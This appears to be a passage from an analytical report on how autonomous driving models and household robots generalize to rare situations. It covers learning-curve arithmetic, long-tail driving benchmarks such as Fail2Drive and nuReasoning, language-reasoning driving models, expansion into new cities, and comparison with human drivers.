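Suppose situations come in groups of m, all about equally rare, and a car that meets any one situation learns to handle its whole group. If each situation has probability p, each encounter has probability mp of coming from a given group. After n encounters, the chance that the car still can't handle that group is (1 − mp)^n, or about e^(−mpn). A car that only memorizes situations would need about mn encounters to do as well, so this kind of generalization in effect multiplies experience by m.

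If each fix covered 100 of Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise, the car would average 2.7 million miles between surprises after a billion miles of driving, compared with 1.01 million if each fix covered only one. Fixing one kind at a time, it would take 100 billion miles to reach the 2.7 million average.

If the tail follows a power law, a hundredfold multiplier cuts the failure rate by a factor of 100^α, which is 10 when the tail exponent a is 2 but only 2.5 when it is 1.25. The slope of the curve stays the same, so the next tenfold cut still requires the same multiple of experience. For a fleet whose experience doubles every six months, the multiplier is equivalent to a head start of 3.3 years.

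The slope itself improves if lessons from common situations carry over to rare ones. Suppose the car needs about 1/p^b total encounters to master a situation with probability p. The memorizing model has b = 1, and Mobileye's argument that common scenes drown out rare ones amounts to b = 2. Carry-over pushes b below 1, because the car learns something about the T-shirt from ordinary octagons, pedestrians and printed clothes. After n encounters, the car can handle every situation with probability above n^(−1/b), so its failure rate falls as n^(−α/b). With b = 1/2, the learning exponent doubles from α to 2α.

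| What a lesson covers | Encounters needed to learn the T-shirt | Experience for a tenfold cut in failures, a = 2 | Experience for a tenfold cut in failures, a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One situation | 100 million | 100 times as much | 100,000 times as much |
| 100 equally rare situations | 1 million | 100 times as much | 100,000 times as much |
| Rarer situations too (b = 1/2) | 10,000 | 10 times as much | about 320 times as much |

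In the last row, the car can handle the T-shirt after 10,000 encounters, although the chance that it has seen one by then is only about 1 in 10,000.

Carry-over is unlikely to help in every situation, though. Suppose 1% of the initial risk lies in situations that share nothing with ordinary driving. With a = 2, and ignoring constant factors, the failure rate is then roughly 1/n + 0.01/√n. These situations cause half of the failures after 10,000 encounters and 91% after a million, when the curve has nearly returned to its old slope. A developer who extrapolated from the early part of the curve would greatly overestimate later improvement.

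### Driving tests with new kinds of situation

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, wrote 17 new classes of scenario for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and barred developers from training on them. They paired each of 100 changed routes with a familiar one at the same place and in the same traffic, so a difference in results comes from the change alone. For example, an animal instead of a pedestrian crosses the road, or a vehicle is parked at an odd angle. In some scenarios the right response is to do nothing, such as when a traffic cone is in the next lane. A rule-based program that could read the simulator's internal data completed 95% of the changed routes, so they are solvable.

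On average, the success rates of seven learned driving models were 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones. TransFuser++, which did best on the changed routes, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, so its earlier training on pictures and text did not prevent a drop.

Most of the models' abilities therefore carried over to the new scenarios. Performance fell most in scenarios that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. In that category, a score combining success with driving quality fell by 53.6% on average for the four strongest models. In one case, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive on at full speed.

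If what systems lack in rare events is often the right response, that may be easier to supply than the long tail of such events suggests. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) distinguishes the open-ended range of rare scenarios from the few behaviours they require. For example, hard braking is the right response to a deer, a sofa or a fallen motorcyclist. The researchers trained the driving model ReCogDrive on edited scenes with hazards in the car's path but no animals. They adjusted only the part of the model that produces actions, yet it also braked for kinds of object that were missing from those scenes. This suggests that its vision-language part already detected whether the way ahead was clear.

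*RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a similar effect from training a model on the moments before its own mistakes. The model's success rate on the changed Fail2Drive routes was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's, and it stopped for fully blocked roads, a scenario not included in its training. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a supervising program to existing driving models, including BridgeDrive. With it, BridgeDrive's success rate on unfamiliar routes rose from 75.0% to 85.3%, while its driving score on familiar routes hardly changed.

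A small road test provides similar evidence. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, researchers added pedestrians stepping out from behind obstacles to reconstructions of real scenes. After five rounds of training on these scenes, the model ReCogDrive avoided a collision in 76.5% of the sealed test cases, up from 39.0%, and another model rose from 26.1% to 57.9%. On a full-size vehicle, with no further training on real roads, the retrained ReCogDrive passed safely in four of five attempts, compared with one of five before retraining. Even if the training had made no difference, the retrained model would do at least this much better by chance about one time in ten.

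Together these results suggest that one lesson can cover a group of related situations. They are weaker evidence about how success on unseen kinds of situation changes with ordinary experience, because none of them measures that success as experience grows. The best hint remains the Li Auto experiment, in which additional ordinary driving data narrowed the gap on types of scenario missing from the training data.

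### Models that reason in words

Some developers try to get broader understanding by having the model explain a scene before it acts. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) works in three steps.

1. A vision-language model receives recent camera images and the car's own motion.
2. It writes a short explanation that links what it sees to a decision. At an all-way stop, for instance, it might write that the car must yield because an SUV and a pickup are already in the intersection.
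3. A second network turns the explanation and the images into a path for the next six seconds or so.

NVIDIA drew on 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities and labelled 700,000 video clips with explanations. It then used reinforcement learning to reward sound reasoning (as graded by a larger model), a good path, and agreement between the two. The reward for agreement addresses a known weakness of models trained only to imitate explanations, which may write one thing and do another.

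NVIDIA compared this model with one trained to output only a path. Explanations reduced the error in the predicted path by 5% on ordinary test clips, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres, and by nearly 13% on a set of hard clips, from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. The larger improvement on hard clips is consistent with reasoning helping most in rare situations. But the measure uses the best of six predicted paths, and a car can follow only one. In closed-loop simulation, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

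It is harder to tell whether the reasoning itself caused the improvement. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of one driving model on the same clips. Adding explanations and other reasoning labels to the training raised the model's planning score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100, even though it wrote nothing while driving. A version that wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path scored 70.23, against 70.91 for the comparable silent version, and took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2, long enough for a car at 40 miles an hour to travel about 30 metres. The labels evidently taught the model something useful about scenes, but writing out the reasoning did not raise its planning score further.

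Results from a much simpler model are another reason for caution. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a model with 68 million weights and no language reasoning, trained in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public data. It scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator, although its training included about seven hours of scenes made for that simulator. KE:SAI puts much of its effort into preventing the model from learning shortcuts. For example, a model given its current speed can match most recorded driving by predicting that the speed will stay the same, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI withholds the speed until the network has learned to interpret the camera images. Some failures in unfamiliar situations may come from shortcuts like this one rather than a lack of reasoning.

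A model's familiarity with the test also affects its results. When Liu and colleagues tested the original Alpamayo models on rare events for OpenLongTail, they collided in about 60% of cases. Further training on only random clips prevented most of these collisions for one of the models. The test was small, but it suggests that a lack of rare examples was not the main problem.

Companies are adopting these models anyway. NVIDIA opened a larger version to commercial use in August 2026, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. Waymo uses vision-language models to interpret complicated scenes, including police hand signals. To save time, the compact model in NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) writes out its reasoning only when needed, and goes from camera image to path in 160 to 190 milliseconds. The car must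 therefore detect that a scene is unusual before reasoning about it, which is also the difficulty in deciding when to call remote assistance.

### How long-tail tests choose their cases

A high score on a "long-tail" test shows generalization only if the cases are new to the model, and these tests differ a great deal in how new their cases are.

| Test | How researchers chose the cases | Share of driving kept | What is new to the model |
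|---|---|---|---|
| *WOD-E2E* | Rules and a language model searched Waymo's logs, then people checked | 0.03% | The clips, and some of the cities |
| nuReasoning | A language model scored clips from Motional's logs, then people checked | about 1% | The clips, but not the types of scenario |
| Hard clips for Alpamayo-R1 | NVIDIA selected difficult cases from its own data | not stated | The clips and the regions |
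| Fail2Drive | Researchers wrote new scenarios in a simulator | none, as the scenarios are artificial | The classes of scenario |

For *WOD-E2E*, Waymo sorted its logs into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists and debris. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic rules and Google's Gemini model kept 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about a third of that, or roughly one mile in 3,000. A clip may show something much rarer, but the categories are familiar to any robotaxi company, and the 2,037 training clips cover them too.

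People rated three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and a model's score depends on how closely its path matches a well-rated one. A path far from all three still gets a 4, so the scores bunch together. A lightweight model without language scored 7.54, two models that generate paths by diffusion scored 7.72 and 7.78, and three that reason in words scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99. The model that scored 7.99 was trained with the test's scoring method as its reward. Reasoning in words may help, but these scores don't separate its effect from other differences between the models.

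Motional, a robotaxi developer, built the nuReasoning dataset with the University of California, Los Angeles. Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, says that its 105 hours of clips came from 10,000 hours of human driving. Gemini rated the difficulty of each candidate clip from 1 to 10, and people reviewed those that scored 5 or more. Huang and colleagues then divided the clips into training and test sets with similar mixes of scenario type and difficulty. This split is sensible for measuring progress on known scenario types, but it prevents testing on unknown ones. Only 0.4% of the clips scored 9 or 10, the hardest band, so the 1,000 test clips include about four of them.

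Their selection rule also required an unusual element to change what the driver did, so it would miss the student's T-shirt, just as a search for unusual driving would.

Alpamayo 1.5 was not trained on nuReasoning and scored 50.45, well below every model that was. But its collision score of 90.3 was about the same as that of three established designs trained on the dataset (88.9 to 90.9). It lost most of its points for "human-likeness", which measures how closely a path follows the recorded driver's and makes up half of the weighted part of the score. So the low total mostly reflects driving that differed from the recorded driver's, and Alpamayo's ability to avoid collisions seems to have transferred fairly well.

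### New cities

Every expansion into a new city tests generalization outside a simulator. The 271 million miles in Waymo's safety comparison came from five cities, an average of 54 million each, but by August 2026 its fleet was in 15 metropolitan areas. The whole service drives 50 million miles a quarter, so none of the newer areas can have had anywhere near 54 million miles of local driving. Waymo evidently does not need to learn each city from scratch.

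Mileage understates the local preparation, though. Waymo makes detailed maps of an area and uses them to speed up its validation, so it can carry passengers without a driver from the first trip. Having a map of a city's lanes and junctions in advance is different from understanding a street the car has never seen. The flood in San Antonio and the closed freeway lanes also show that experience did not fully carry over to new places and road types.

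The most important measure here is how much local mapping and supervised driving Waymo does in each new city before removing the driver. If that amount kept falling from city to city and the failure rate in the first months did not rise, lessons from earlier cities would clearly be carrying over. If the amount of preparation stayed the same, Waymo would be expanding mainly by repeating the work.

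Published tests are only partial substitutes. Some cities in *WOD-E2E* appear only in the test set, but the leaderboard combines their results with those from familiar cities. When Huang and colleagues trained their model on a different driving dataset, it scored 52.63 on nuReasoning, compared with 64.98 when trained on nuReasoning itself. The two datasets differ in sensors and difficulty as well as location, so the gap does not measure how much a new city alone lowers the score.

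### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Nearly every home is an unfamiliar environment for a household robot. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied which kind of experience helps a robot arm most in places it has not been. They collected more than 40,000 human demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

Robots' performance with new objects in new environments improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Four people used this result to gather enough varied data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks in new environments with new objects.

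Hours of operation are therefore a poor measure of a robot's experience. A robot that folds 10,000 towels in one laundry room learns little about other laundry rooms. If 10,000 robots work in separate homes, they encounter a lot of variety in their first week and much less after that. These diminishing returns are unrelated to rare events, and a company can offset them by moving into more homes.

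In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained a model on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework, together with data from other robots and from the web. It then had the model clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. With about 100 homes in the training set, the model did these chores nearly as well as one that had also trained on data from the test homes.

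But a new kitchen is a very common kind of novelty, and at a 90% success rate, a robot that attempted 30 tasks a day would fail at three of them. That might be acceptable when handling towels but not boiling water. Later in 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that a newer model, trained on its own attempts and on human corrections, roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks and ran an espresso machine for 13 hours. Each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes a little over three such halvings.

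### What an average score hides

A car's average success rate in unfamiliar situations is a poor guide to its safety because its failures may come in situations where mistakes do serious harm. Two cars that each handle 990 of 1,000 unfamiliar situations correctly both score 99%, even if one brakes needlessly in the remaining ten and the other drives into a pedestrian each time.

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had human reviewers compare each model's path with the recorded driver's in 151 scenes from Waymo's long-tail set and judge whether the model's path added any danger. The researchers had to rebuild Poutine, the reasoning model that led Waymo's published results. Their version added at least one danger in 65% of scenes, while RAP, a conventional model, did so in 51%. Among the paths with the highest official scores, 40% still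 added a danger.

The list of 32 dangers includes poor-quality driving as well as likely crashes, so those percentages are less alarming than they sound. Collision dangers appeared in 9% to 17% of scenes, depending on the model. That is still alarming, because people had managed to drive through these situations. However, the test judged only a single plan, and a real car would keep updating its path.

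Small tests also provide little evidence about rare failures. If Fail2Drive's 17 classes were a random sample of unfamiliar situations and a model passed every one, it could still fail in up to 16% of such classes, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 1% would require about 300 classes without a failure, all of them new to the model.

Confident errors are especially dangerous because a car that doesn't register a problem will neither slow down nor ask for help. In one of Fail2Drive's scenarios, a wall blocks the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that the score of every model they examined closely fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and identified the vehicle in the picture. TransFuser++ also failed, although it had lidar, which would have measured the distance to the wall. Such walls are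 rare on real roads, but the scenario shows that a model can form a coherent interpretation of a scene that is completely wrong.

### The comparison with human drivers

People are the best evidence that such limits are not permanent. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers about 780,000 miles, and has less than a 1% chance of encountering an event that occurs once in 100 million miles. Yet there is only about one road death per 80 million miles, or roughly one for every 100 driving lifetimes, so people must handle most rare situations correctly without having met them before.

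Olson's 16-year-old is a less flattering example, since new drivers crash more often than experienced ones and are evidently still learning. They also bring experience from outside driving. By the age of 16, a person has been awake for around 80,000 hours, about the length of the driving data behind *Alpamayo-R1*. Little of that time was spent driving, but it taught the person how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Training on general video and text is meant to give cars the same background, and the ReCogDrive result suggests that it partly works.

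Thousands of robotaxis running the same software share the same blind spots, whereas a human driver's blind spot affects only one car. For example, seven Waymos drove into construction zones on the same day in May 2026. A fleet may therefore need to generalize better than a person does before its failures are as tolerable as a person's.
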